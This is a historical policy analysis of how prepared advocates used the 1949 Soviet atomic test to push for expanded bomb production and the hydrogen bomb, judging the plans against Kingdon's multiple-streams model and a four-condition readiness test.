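# Prepared Advocates and Ready Plans in the Nuclear Shocks of 1949 and 1957, and the Lessons Drawn for AI Policy

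## Policy windows and what counts as a ready proposal

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957. Both events alarmed the American public, and after each one, advocates of more or larger nuclear weapons brought plans to the president, some of which they had drafted well beforehand. John Kingdon's multiple-streams model is a standard account in political science of why such moments favour people who come prepared. Some people who want rules for advanced AI now use similar reasoning when they propose having plans ready for a crisis, so it is worth checking how well the nuclear cases support that reasoning.

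The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the northern Pacific within days. On 9 September, according to the historian William Burr, the Director of Central Intelligence handed President Harry Truman a report whose first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. Truman told the public on 23 September. American analysts had expected a Soviet bomb later. Their *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, gives mid-1950 as a remote possibility and mid-1953 as the most probable date, and according to a CIA history they last circulated that forecast five days before the test. People drew different lessons from it. Truman, in his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), said that the government had always allowed for a foreign bomb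 and that this one strengthened the case for international control of atomic energy. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told the press that all the worry about keeping the atomic secret had been foolish, according to a dispatch in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Advocates of a buildup concluded that the American monopoly was over and that the country needed more powerful weapons.

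The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The satellite weighed 184 pounds and did little except transmit a radio beep, which amateurs around the world could pick up. Americans were worried about the rocket that carried it, a version of the R-7 missile. The Soviet Union had claimed in August to have tested the R-7 at intercontinental range, and the launch made that claim much harder to doubt. Many politicians and newspapers took the launch as proof that the Soviet Union led in missiles and would soon be able to hit American cities with them, and some thought it led in science and schooling too. That went further than the evidence, because a satellite launch shows that a rocket has the thrust to carry a warhead a long way, but not that the warhead would survive re-entry or land near its target. President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the satellite itself raised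 his apprehensions "not one iota".

Neither event required a hydrogen bomb, fallout shelters, or a larger missile force. Someone had to connect the event to the proposal, and Kingdon's model is mostly about how people do that.

### Kingdon's three streams

Officials can attend to only a few of the problems in front of them. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, asks why some problems reach the government's agenda while others do not, and why governments never adopt some of the policies that do get there. Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, worked mainly on the first question in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 23 case studies and four rounds of interviews with people in and around the federal government between 1976 and 1979. According to Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*,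 Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people, who worked primarily on health and transportation. Neither field involves much secrecy, so applying Kingdon's model to decisions that a few cleared officials made in secret calls for some caution.

Kingdon started from the work of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who in 1972 compared universities and similar organisations to garbage cans. People toss in problems and solutions, and which solution gets attached to which problem depends a good deal on what else is in the can at the time. Kingdon adapted this model to the federal government, describing three streams, each with its own participants and pace.

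The problem stream consists of conditions that officials might come to see as needing action. These conditions get their attention through indicators (such as a death rate or a budget deficit), feedback on existing programmes, or a sudden event.

In the policy stream, specialists such as congressional staff, budget officials, academics and interest-group analysts work on proposals. Kingdon compared their ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup". The extracts in University of Utah's *Garbage Can* describe specialists trying ideas on each other over lunch, circulating papers, holding hearings, drafting bills, amending them after criticism and floating them again. Kingdon called this process "softening up", and it often takes years. It improves the proposal and gets the audience used to an idea that sounded odd at first.

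Most ideas do not survive the process. Kingdon found that the survivors tend to meet a handful of criteria:

- Technical feasibility: specialists think the proposal would work and can say how someone would carry it out.
- Fit with the values of the specialists themselves.
- A cost that the expected budget can bear.
- A reasonable prospect that the public will go along and that elected officials will be receptive.

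Specialists apply the last two by guessing ahead, so political judgement enters the drafting long before any politician sees a draft.

The politics stream covers elections, changes of administration, pressure from interest groups and what Kingdon called the national mood, meaning officials' sense of what the public wants. A proposal that was hopeless a month earlier can become viable under a new president, even though neither the proposal nor the problem has changed.

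### How a window opens and closes

From here on, a "policy window" means a short period in which a proposal that could not have been adopted before can be adopted. Kingdon used the term for opportunities to get onto the agenda, and *Alive and Kicking at 40* (Zohlnhöfer and Herweg) describes how later scholars extended his model to the stages that follow. A window opens when a problem becomes pressing or when politics shifts. Some windows are predictable, such as those opened by elections, which were the most frequent source in a quantitative study of Canada cited in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney 2018). Others, including the two in this report, open without warning.

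According to a list the Commons Library draws from Kingdon, a policy window can close when people think someone has fixed the problem, when they see that the effort is going nowhere, when the crisis passes, or when a key official leaves. A window also closes when no single alternative emerges, so a lack of proposals can end the opportunity. Some windows close very quickly. After American mass shootings, public support for stricter gun laws can jump by as much as 20 percent, and interest generally fades within a month, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) think that most windows for major change close before anyone exploits them.

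Change requires someone to join a problem that officials care about to an available proposal, at a moment when politicians have a motive to act. Kingdon called this coupling. Cairney compares it to a space launch, which the controllers abort unless every relevant factor is right. The person who does the coupling is a policy entrepreneur, who spends time, reputation or money to get a proposal adopted and may or may not hold office. Kingdon thought the successful ones had a claim to a hearing, good political connections and, above all, persistence.

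Kingdon did not think entrepreneurs could do much about the timing, and he likened them to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney's review of later research qualifies this for small settings, where one person can sometimes work on the problem, the proposal and the politics together. One example is a Canadian municipality's emergency management policy with $100,000 of funding. The hydrogen bomb was a far larger matter, but in the autumn of 1949 only a small circle of people could discuss it with full information. It seems plausible that individual advocates had more room to act there than Kingdon's picture of Washington suggests.

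### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" for the sudden push that gets a problem noticed, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. His narrower definition comes from his earlier book, *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes that definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and is "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously". The harm falls or could fall on a definable area or community. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get, and many disasters change nothing.

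Sputnik fits most of Birkland's definition, since anyone with the right radio could hear it. The Soviet bomb fits less well. It was sudden for intelligence analysts but perhaps less so for Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian body that ran nuclear weapons development. The National Security Archive counts Strauss among the officials who wanted a detection system to prevent an "atomic Pearl Harbor" while the analysts saw no test coming soon. The public also heard the news two weeks after the president did. This gave insiders a head start, which the definition rules out and which matters when comparing who was prepared. In both cases, the threatened community was the whole country. The term therefore has a looser meaning here: a sudden, widely noticed event that draws officials' attention to a problem.

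Suddenness also affects the argument about blame. DeLeo and colleagues point out that when officials can present an event as unforeseeable, they can blame the failure on chance. Truman's administration did close to the opposite in 1949. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told reporters that the news should not surprise anyone and that the United States was still determined to seek international control, as the Greymouth Evening Star's *American Policy* (1949) reported. He was trying to present the existing policy as the response to the new problem, so advocates of a buildup had to argue that it was not.

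### Why the model favours the prepared

In Kingdon's account, solutions often come before the problems they are used to solve. People develop proposals because they believe in them, or because the proposals would keep them in a job or expand their unit, and then look for a problem to attach them to. Kingdon's best example is urban mass transit. Its advocates promoted much the same buses and trains first as a cure for traffic congestion, then as a way to cut pollution when interest in congestion faded, and then as a way to save energy after the oil shortages of the 1970s.

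Preparation helps because attention shifts in weeks or months, while a proposal for major change can take years to develop and win acceptance. Someone who starts drafting when the window opens will probably finish after it has closed. Kingdon, as quoted by Cairney, says that once the window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch", and so advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". If this is right, officials in a crisis choose among the proposals that are already finished, and people who have one should win more often than their numbers or the merits of their case would suggest.

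The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 fits the model well. DeLeo and colleagues write that the spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Legislators had been arguing over the subject for years, so they had earlier work to build on.

Some exceptions bear on the nuclear cases. Cairney notes that advocates can save years by importing a proposal that another government has already tried, and that in a severe crisis the usual softening up may be unnecessary. DeLeo and colleagues add that many laws passed after disasters put more money into existing institutions, which requires very little planning from advocates. If Congress or the president responded to a Soviet success by enlarging existing programmes, the outcome could look like the result of preparation when it was closer to an automatic reaction. It is harder to judge whether the model explains outcomes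 or only redescribes them, and doing so requires examining the cases first.

### The four conditions of readiness

"Having a plan" can mean anything from a remark at dinner to a costed programme with a draft budget. To compare the cases at all, one needs a stricter meaning. A proposal counts as ready here if it meets four conditions:

1. Its authors wrote it before the shock.
2. It says who does what, at what cost.
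3. It has met expert objections.
4. It has a sponsor who can reach the decision-maker.

This working test is the report's own. Kingdon offers no such checklist, though each condition has a basis in his model. Each plan in the nuclear cases is dated and judged under this test.

For the Soviet bomb, the safe cut-off for a ready plan is 29 August 1949, the day of the test, because insiders could begin revising their plans well before Truman's announcement. For Sputnik it is 4 October 1957. The Gaither report, a study of American defences by a panel of outside experts, reached the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign and military policy, on 7 November 1957, almost five weeks after Sputnik. Whether it counts as ready depends on when the panel settled its recommendations. A plan written too late for one shock can also be ready for the next. Paul Nitze's group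 at the State Department drafted NSC 68, a call for a large military buildup, by April 1950, more than seven months after the Soviet test but about ten weeks before the Korean War.

The condition about tasks and costs separates a programme from an aim such as "regain the lead". A programme might ask a named agency to build a stated number of missiles by a stated year for a stated sum. Officials sometimes adopt aims alone. Cairney describes British governments that enthusiastically committed to "prevention" in public services without settling what anyone would deliver. An advocate who wins such a commitment has made some progress but still has most of the work to do.

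A proposal meets expert objections if its advocates can answer them. The critics don't have to agree, which would be too much to ask of any weapons proposal in this period, but a plan that its advocates have shown only to friends does not qualify. The sponsor must be able to put the plan before the president or someone whose advice the president is waiting for. A sympathetic senator with no access to the White House would not be enough for a decision that only the president could make.

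The test deliberately omits two of Kingdon's criteria: political acceptance and fit with prevailing values. If a plan counted as ready only when the president was inclined to accept it, nearly every plan that won would count as ready, and the comparison would be worthless. Without these criteria, the test will sometimes pass a plan that had no real chance in the politics of its day. That is tolerable, because a claim about the advantages of preparation should be falsifiable.

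## Weapons plans already under way before September 1949

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, the American government was already reviewing a plan to make many more atomic bombs. That plan had a price and a completion date. The hydrogen bomb, which the people working on it called the Super, was much further off. Work on it consisted mostly of calculations that nobody yet had the computers to finish.

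### The plan to make more atomic bombs

An atomic bomb works by fission. A neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Both materials were slow and expensive to produce. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the AEC's contractors separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium by pumping it as a gas through a long series of porous barriers. At Hanford, Washington, they made plutonium by exposing uranium to neutrons in reactors. The number of bombs the country could build depended on the output of these two sites and on how much material each bomb needed.

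In April and May 1948 the AEC tested three new bomb designs in the Pacific, in a series called Operation Sandstone. Los Alamos, the AEC's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, wanted to show that it could get larger explosions from less material, according to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of a dissertation on the laboratory. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the AEC, reports that the tests went so well that Los Alamos stopped making the old bomb cores before the third shot. The new model had standard parts that factories could mass-produce. Until then Air Force planners had assumed that bombs would stay scarce for perhaps ten or twenty years.

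Tight budgets also favoured building more atomic bombs. Truman was holding down defence spending, and James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense until the spring of 1949, saw the bombs as a way to get the most defence from a small budget. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the armed forces' atomic weapons unit, was willing to plan for thousands of them. In January 1949 the Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed services dealt with the AEC, gave formal notice that the requirement for bombs should rise substantially, though it did not yet have a figure.

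William Webster, the utilities executive who chaired that committee, got his figure by touring the plants. He and Nichols asked the contractors the most the existing facilities could produce and what it would cost to expand them by various multiples. On 26 May, seven weeks after Truman had approved a production level for 1949, Webster sent the AEC a larger set of requirements. Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, told the commissioners on 24 June that meeting them would require a cooling-water plant for a new reactor at Hanford and another gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, at a cost of at least $230 million.

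David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, disliked the method more than the number. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he thought Webster was ordering bombs as if they were mess kits, using rules of thumb about plant capacity that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would then dignify as a military requirement. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, had a similar complaint but drew the opposite conclusion. In a letter of 14 July to the new Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, he wrote that past requirements had reflected only what the AEC could make, and that an independent judgement of wartime needs would justify much more.

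Truman responded on 26 July by sending the question to the NSC. In Truman, in *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, the president put the construction cost at $300 million on a conservative estimate, with another $60 million a year to run the plants. The military wanted to meet its new objectives by 1 January 1956, and the budget had no provision for any of this. Truman appointed the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the AEC chairman as a special committee, and asked them four things:

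- whether the existing programme would keep the country safe until 1956;
- how much security the extra money would buy;
- whether the timing was sound, given the budget, the work on lighter bombs and the effect abroad of so visible an acceleration;
- what would follow from cutting other defence programmes to pay for it.

These questions suggest that Truman might have refused, or at least delayed, his approval. They also suited Lilienthal, who had wanted a review that could examine the basis for the Joint Chiefs' figures and saw the letter as a victory for civilian control.

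But the armed services wrote most of the review's staff draft, which the commissioners discussed on 14 September, according to the Department of Energy's *Research*, a later part of the same official history. The conclusion that more bombs would serve national security came from the Department of Defense alone, and neither the State Department nor the AEC had seen the evidence for it. Johnson refused to let the AEC help set requirements, arguing that a producer should not tell its customer what to buy. In late September Lilienthal still objected to the reasoning, though not to the plants themselves, and on 5 October he reluctantly agreed to send the report to the president.

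Truman approved the expansion on 19 October. He would not ask Congress for extra money at the end of its session, partly because a late request would make the administration's reaction to the Soviet bomb look bigger than it was. The AEC had to start with $30 million from its current funds, which disappointed McMahon.

This plan largely meets the four conditions of readiness. Webster's requirements and Wilson's cost estimate both predate the Soviet test, although the report that presented them to Truman was finished afterwards. The plan named the facilities and the agency that would build them. The cost estimate was still changing, and in late September Lilienthal told the Joint Committee that the two main projects might cost as much as $380 million. The plan's sponsor, the Secretary of Defense, sat on a committee that the president had asked for advice.

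The plan is weakest on the test of expert objections. Nobody seems to have doubted that the AEC could build the plants, since it had built similar ones before. Its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949) chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, were "not satisfied" that existing production was as large as it should be. But Lilienthal had asked why the country needed this number of bombs and not another, and Johnson would not show him the calculations that might have answered the question. The plan therefore passes the test on engineering, but passes on need only if one takes the Joint Chiefs' word.

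The Soviet test's contribution to the approval is harder to judge. The mid-September draft made only one cryptic reference to the Soviet bomb, because the news was still secret, so the Department of Defense must have based its case there mainly on other grounds. The official historians say that the test supplied an impressive new argument for the expansion. It presumably also weakened Truman's worry about how an acceleration would look abroad. Some expansion would probably have gone ahead without the test, perhaps later and after more haggling over the budget. In Kingdon's terms, the military already had a solution, which it had justified by Sandstone and tight budgets, and the Soviet test was a new problem that fitted it. Gordon Dean, an AEC commissioner, said that autumn that the agency was "in an unusual state of readiness".

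### How the Super was supposed to work

A hydrogen bomb gets most of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join to form heavier ones. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they join only if they collide very fast. In a bomb, this requires temperatures of hundreds of millions of degrees. In the 1940s, only a fission bomb could produce such temperatures on earth.

The intended fuel was deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus has a neutron as well as the usual proton. It occurs naturally in water, and physicists expected it to cost cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for fissile material. In the design later called the "classical" Super, a fission bomb would heat one part of a mass of liquid deuterium until it began to fuse, and the reaction would then spread through the rest. The size of the explosion had no obvious upper limit, because a designer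 could increase it by adding more deuterium. In May 1945 Oppenheimer guessed at a force equal to between 10 million and 100 million tons of TNT. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was equal to about 15,000 tons.

The difficulty was igniting the fuel and keeping it burning. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) explains that by February 1944, physicists at Los Alamos were worried that the deuterium would lose heat too quickly. In very hot matter, fast-moving electrons pass energy to the surrounding radiation, which carries it away. If the fuel lost heat faster than fusion supplied it, the reaction would die out.

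Their proposed remedy was tritium, a form of hydrogen with two neutrons in its nucleus. A mixture of deuterium and tritium ignites at a much lower temperature than deuterium alone. But tritium is radioactive, half of it decays in about twelve years, and almost none exists in nature. The AEC would have to make it in a reactor, where lithium absorbs neutrons and splits into helium and tritium. *Making Light of the Light Elements*, another chapter of the Los Alamos dissertation, cites a September 1945 estimate that tritium would cost $40,000 a gram.

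The more serious objection was that making tritium would reduce plutonium production. A reactor has a limited number of neutrons to spare, and each one can make either an atom of plutonium or an atom of tritium. A plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much, so a kilogram of tritium would mean about 80 fewer kilograms of plutonium, enough for about a dozen Nagasaki-type bombs. The whole American stockpile in 1948 was about 50 bomb cores. Hanford could have made a few hundred grams of tritium over a few years if the AEC had been willing to give up fission bombs for it, but it could not have made a few thousand grams. Nobody knew which amount a Super would need, and the early estimates by Edward Teller and his colleagues turned out to be far too low.

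### Seven years of low priority

Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, and Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, discussed the idea of a fusion bomb, known as the Super, over lunch early in 1942. The fission bomb then looked so easy that some of the physicists expected to spend most of their time on fusion. The fission bomb proved harder, and Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos during the war, gave the Super few people. Teller still worked on it almost exclusively during the last year of the war. In October 1944 he reported that the Super would probably become feasible soon after the first fission bomb, with about 100 scientists and technicians. A year later he thought the United States could build one in five years.

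In April 1946 Los Alamos held a three-day conference to review the design of the Super, the closest it came to a review by outside experts before 1949. The committee that wrote the report, which included Teller, concluded that a Super could probably be built and would work, and that simple changes would fix any parts that proved doubtful. The committee also warned that the project would absorb a considerable share of the country's atomic resources, and left the decision to the highest level of government. Several of the best-qualified critics stayed away, among them Oppenheimer, Fermi and Hans Bethe, who had headed theoretical physics at Los Alamos. Philip Morrison, another veteran of the laboratory, thought the work so far was ingenious but uncritical, and had urged a sceptical colleague to attend for that reason. The report's optimism therefore carries less weight than it would have after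 a hard review.

The AEC took over the programme in 1947 and continued it slowly. That March, Fermi told the General Advisory Committee that the work needed a theorist of Teller's ability who was also very pessimistic about the Super's chances. Oppenheimer proposed giving the work low priority. He did not expect anyone to settle the question within five years and thought a full analysis might come between 1952 and 1967.

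One smaller fusion project did have a timetable. In June 1948 the committee recommended work on a "booster", an ordinary fission bomb with a little deuterium and tritium at its core. Extra neutrons from the fusion reactions would make the fission more efficient, and the experiment would show whether the reactions behaved as expected. The committee thought the work would take two to five years, and the AEC scheduled a trial for its 1951 tests. A working booster would have been useful, but it would not have shown how to make a large mass of deuterium burn.

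Teller calculated in 1952 that between 1947 and 1949 only three senior physicists had worked on the Super, for eleven months in total, with two or three assistants doing calculations for a year. He had reasons by then to stress the neglect, but Bethe, who disagreed with him about much else, also remembered practically no work in those years. According to the Department of Energy history, however, the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann and several colleagues had worked out by early 1949 what they would have to compute to learn whether the fuel would burn. They could not run the calculation because von Neumann had not finished building the computer. In 1947 and early 1948, preparations for Sandstone had also taken up every punched-card machine at Los Alamos.

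Nobody in authority was pressing for more. The armed forces had little interest in the Super and had not asked for one. On 27 July 1949, the day after Truman signed his letter about production, Lilienthal told the Military Liaison Committee that theoretical studies were continuing at a pace that did not seriously interfere with more urgent work. On 23 August, six days before the Soviet test, Teller himself put the Super last when he sent Bradbury, by then the director of Los Alamos, a list of subjects for a September meeting on weapons.

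The Super did not meet the standard for a ready proposal. Its advocates had written about it for years and had a theory of how it might work, which Teller and Ulam would replace in 1951. They had no design whose price anyone could estimate, because the price depended on an unknown amount of tritium. They also could not answer the objection about heat loss. At the end of September, General James McCormack, who ran the AEC's weapons division, told the Joint Committee that nobody knew how to reach the necessary temperatures and pressures, even with a fission bomb. He added that a Super would probably be too heavy for an aircraft and might have to travel by train or ship. Teller was persistent, as Kingdon thought a good entrepreneur should be, but he was a professor at Chicago who spent his summers at Los Alamos, and he had no direct route to the president. Truman does not seem to have known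 that the Super was a possibility.

### What the advocates had asked for before the test

Ernest Lawrence, who invented the cyclotron and ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, campaigned hard for the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, in October 1949. He had long favoured a large arsenal. At a meeting of the government's advisers on postwar atomic policy on 31 May 1945, he argued for more production plants and a sizeable stockpile of bombs. Yet in September 1945 he served with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Arthur Compton on a panel that advised against developing a hydrogen bomb. Compton summed up their view by writing that they would rather lose a war than win it through the disaster such a weapon would cause.

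Galison and Bernstein count Lawrence among the moral opponents of the Super in 1945 on this basis, but the documents they cite for the episode are a collective report and a letter by Compton, so it isn't clear how strongly Lawrence felt. In the same month he had a colleague estimate the cost of making tritium, which suggests that his objections were not very strong. He was considering using Berkeley's cyclotrons to make it. Over the next four years he paid little or no attention to the Super, and his advice to Washington on weapons was mostly about radiological warfare, the use of radioactive material as a poison. In 1949 he therefore had prestige and energy to offer, but no plan for a Super.

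McMahon and his aide William Borden had thought much harder about what they wanted, which was more atomic bombs. In November 1944, Borden was flying home from a bombing raid when a German V-2 rocket streaked past his aircraft. The experience led him to write the book *There Will Be No Time*, which argued that future wars would end too quickly for armies and factories to matter and that the country needed an atomic force ready to strike back at once. In 1949 he became executive director of the Joint Committee's staff. McMahon's letter to Johnson that July reflected Borden's thinking. It argued that strategic bombing with atomic weapons was the keystone of American military policy, so the country could never have too many of them.

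McMahon used this letter again on 28 September, five days after Truman's announcement. He read it into the record when Lilienthal told the Joint Committee that speeding up existing work would be enough. The letter's argument had no upper limit, so it was easy to extend to a larger weapon. But it did not provide a programme, and McMahon depended on the AEC and the armed forces to say what to build.

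Lewis Strauss's finished plan was for detecting Soviet tests rather than building weapons. In April 1947, soon after joining the AEC, he wrote that continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to learn that another country had tested a bomb. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, which relies partly on Strauss's memoirs, describes what followed. The intelligence service estimated that a system would take two years. Forrestal, then Secretary of the Navy, assumed somebody was already keeping watch. Strauss told him that if the armed services would not do the monitoring, the AEC would have to ask for money to buy its own aircraft, and Congress would learn that nobody had been looking. General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, gave the job to the Air Force.

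Strauss's proposal also survived serious criticism. In December 1947 a panel under Oppenheimer seriously doubted that the technique would work, because the debris from an explosion high in the air might be too fine and too thinly spread to collect. A chemist at Tracerlab, a small Boston firm, calculated that the debris would condense into larger particles, and aircraft proved this during the Sandstone tests by catching fragments thousands of miles away. Regular flights from Alaska began in April 1949 and produced 111 false alarms before the real detection on 3 September.

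The Soviet government had kept its test secret, so without these flights Americans would probably have learned of it later, and perhaps on Moscow's terms. Strauss thus did much to create the opportunity that he and the other advocates would use, but he does not appear to have prepared a weapons proposal for it. He knew of the suspected test by 14 September, when he and two other commissioners discussed how to announce it, but did not draft his first memorandum on the Super until 30 September. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) dated the government's consideration of the weapon from that memorandum, which he had written after the president's announcement.

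## How the hydrogen bomb's advocates won Truman's decision, September 1949 to January 1950

On 5 October 1949, twelve days after Truman announced the Soviet test, Lewis Strauss sent the other four members of the AEC a memorandum calling for "an intensive effort to get ahead with the Super". In The New York Review of Books (1982), McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, called this the first recorded recommendation in the debate. Strauss was willing to commit as much talent and money as the first atomic bombs had taken, which set a rough ceiling on spending, but he had no estimate of what a Super would cost and no account of how to build one.

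Strauss asked the AEC to refer the question to its General Advisory Committee (GAC), which unanimously opposed an all-out effort at the end of October. He also had a private route to the president through his old friend Admiral Sidney Souers, who ran the NSC's staff. Strauss asked Souers whether Truman knew that such a weapon might be possible. Souers did not know, so he asked Truman. *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (Meade, 2018) quotes an interview many years later in which Souers recalled that Truman had said no, "but you tell Strauss to go to it and fast." The exact words may be unreliable, and Bundy describes a milder response, in which Truman encouraged Strauss to bring the matter up for an early decision. In both accounts, Truman encouraged one of the five commissioners on a question that the AEC had not yet discussed with the president.

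Most officials who wanted a response to the Soviet test asked for more of what they already had. At Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury proposed a six-day week, more theoretical physicists and faster work on all kinds of weapons, including the booster. Other AEC divisions wanted more uranium ore and more production plants. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York 1975) describes the Super as the one radically different proposal. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later became a critic of the arms race.

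### Lawrence's plan for heavy-water reactors

Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez became interested in the Super in the same week as Strauss's memorandum. Their steps are known almost day by day because Alvarez kept a diary, which he used when he testified at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. On 5 October Alvarez and the chemist Wendell Latimer worried that Soviet scientists might already be working on a Super. On 6 October Alvarez and Lawrence telephoned Teller at Los Alamos to ask how far the theory had come since the war. They were about to leave for Washington to discuss radiological warfare and took an earlier flight to stop at Los Alamos on the way. Teller and others told them there on 7 October that the Super had a good chance if enough tritium was available.

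By the next day they were in Washington, telling AEC officials that Berkeley would build a reactor to make the tritium. On 10 October they had lunch with McMahon, who was enthusiastic, and called on Lilienthal, who was not.

The reactor they had in mind would use heavy water, in which deuterium takes the place of ordinary hydrogen. Reactors like Hanford's need a material to slow neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. Hanford used graphite. Heavy water absorbs fewer neutrons than graphite, leaving more to turn lithium into tritium. Canada already had a heavy-water reactor running at Chalk River, Ontario, so Lawrence did not have to invent one.

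This plan took about three days to put together. Lawrence's laboratory had built cyclotrons but never a reactor, and he seems to have had no costed proposal for one before the Soviet test. His only known earlier work on the subject was the 1945 estimate of tritium's cost. But he had a working foreign model to copy, one of the shortcuts that Cairney says can save an advocate years of preparation.

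The reactor plan did fairly well with experts, perhaps because they could support it without supporting the Super. Glenn Seaborg, the only GAC member who missed its October meeting, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand about Lawrence's proposal. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes his view that the committee should "heartily endorse" it if asked, and treats the letter as an exception to the committee's unanimous stand. But York notes that the members who attended also recommended a project to produce spare neutrons, which could make tritium and other useful materials. Walter Zinn, who ran the AEC's reactor laboratory at Argonne, came to favour small enriched-uranium reactors over the heavy-water type, but this was an engineering disagreement that didn't depend on settling the question of the Super.

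Berkeley never got its reactor. The AEC hired the chemical company Du Pont to build heavy-water reactors, broadly similar to the Canadian one, at Savannah River in South Carolina. The first started up at the end of 1953. By then the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb that did not need large amounts of tritium.

So Lawrence's plan fails the first condition of readiness and only partly meets the second, since he could name a laboratory and a type of reactor but could not give a reliable cost. It was still the most concrete proposal the Super's advocates had in October. McMahon and the AEC could picture it, and it came from a Nobel laureate who had delivered large projects before.

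### The advocates find allies

Teller spent October trying to recruit physicists. On October 12 he wrote to senior colleagues at Los Alamos that the Soviet rate of progress seemed at least comparable to the American one. He asked Fermi, who declined, and travelled to Cornell to ask Bethe, who wavered and then also declined. Their refusals were a serious setback because the calculations needed physicists of their quality. In late November, McMahon was still telling Truman that he hoped to see both men at Los Alamos.

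The advocates had much more success with people who controlled money or weapons. York lists eight advocates who had settled on the Super as the main answer to the Soviet bomb: Teller, Lawrence, Alvarez, Latimer, Strauss, McMahon, McMahon's aide William Borden, and Robert LeBaron of the Department of Defense. They soon began pressing their case in the Pentagon. The armed forces had shown little interest in a Super before September, but General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, now told McMahon's committee that it would become the main weapon of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the long-range bombers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009) reports this testimony and a meeting between Teller and McMahon after the GAC met. Teller, who had no design, argued there that nobody could judge the military value of thermonuclear weapons without knowing more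 about them, and so used the lack of knowledge as a reason to proceed.

McMahon also sent a subcommittee of the Joint Committee to Berkeley and Los Alamos. In the AEC's words, it "came away with enthusiasm for an immediate program, at highest priority." The visits were hardly an independent check, since the legislators would meet Lawrence and Teller there. McMahon himself toured Los Alamos, Argonne and Hanford.

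Lilienthal forwarded the AEC's own advice to Truman on 9 November. In the memorandum, *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949), he and his colleagues warned that several scientists had become "missionaries" for the project, that equally distinguished people opposed it, and that the Joint Committee would probably act within weeks. They wanted Truman to decide, and to explain the matter to the public, before leaks and politically motivated statements pre-empted him.

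The commissioners agreed on most of the technical points. They told Truman that:

- a Super would release between 100 and 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and its makers could increase that indefinitely by adding cheap fuel;
- it had a better than even chance of working and would take at least three years to develop;
- probably only a full test would show whether it worked;
- it might not add greatly to the area the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with using the same resources for fission bombs.

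The AEC commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the weapon at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted Truman first to approach the Soviet government secretly about international controls and then, if that failed and the armed forces agreed, to go ahead publicly. Strauss also thought the memorandum should wait for the views of the State and Defense Departments. His colleagues preferred to let Truman ask for those himself. This may have helped Strauss more than them, because it moved the decision out of the AEC, where he was in the minority, and towards departments likely to take his side.

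### McMahon's arithmetic

On 21 November, McMahon sent Truman a letter of about 5,000 words that Borden had helped him write. He apologised for its length, saying it was easily the longest letter he had ever sent Truman. The letter was the fullest case anyone made for the Super that autumn.

In *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, McMahon accused the opponents of contradicting themselves. They said the Super was so terrible that it differed in kind from existing bombs, but also that existing bombs could do the same military job. He estimated that matching one Super would take about 23 fission bombs of the current type if it destroyed 150 square miles, and about 143 if it destroyed 1,000. Developing it, he wrote, would cost only $200 million or $300 million, less than a sixth of what the Manhattan Project had cost.

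The figures are roughly consistent with each other. Dividing 150 square miles by 23 gives about 6.5 square miles for each fission bomb, and dividing 1,000 by 143 gives about 7. McMahon was therefore assuming that one existing bomb would destroy a circle about a mile and a half in radius.

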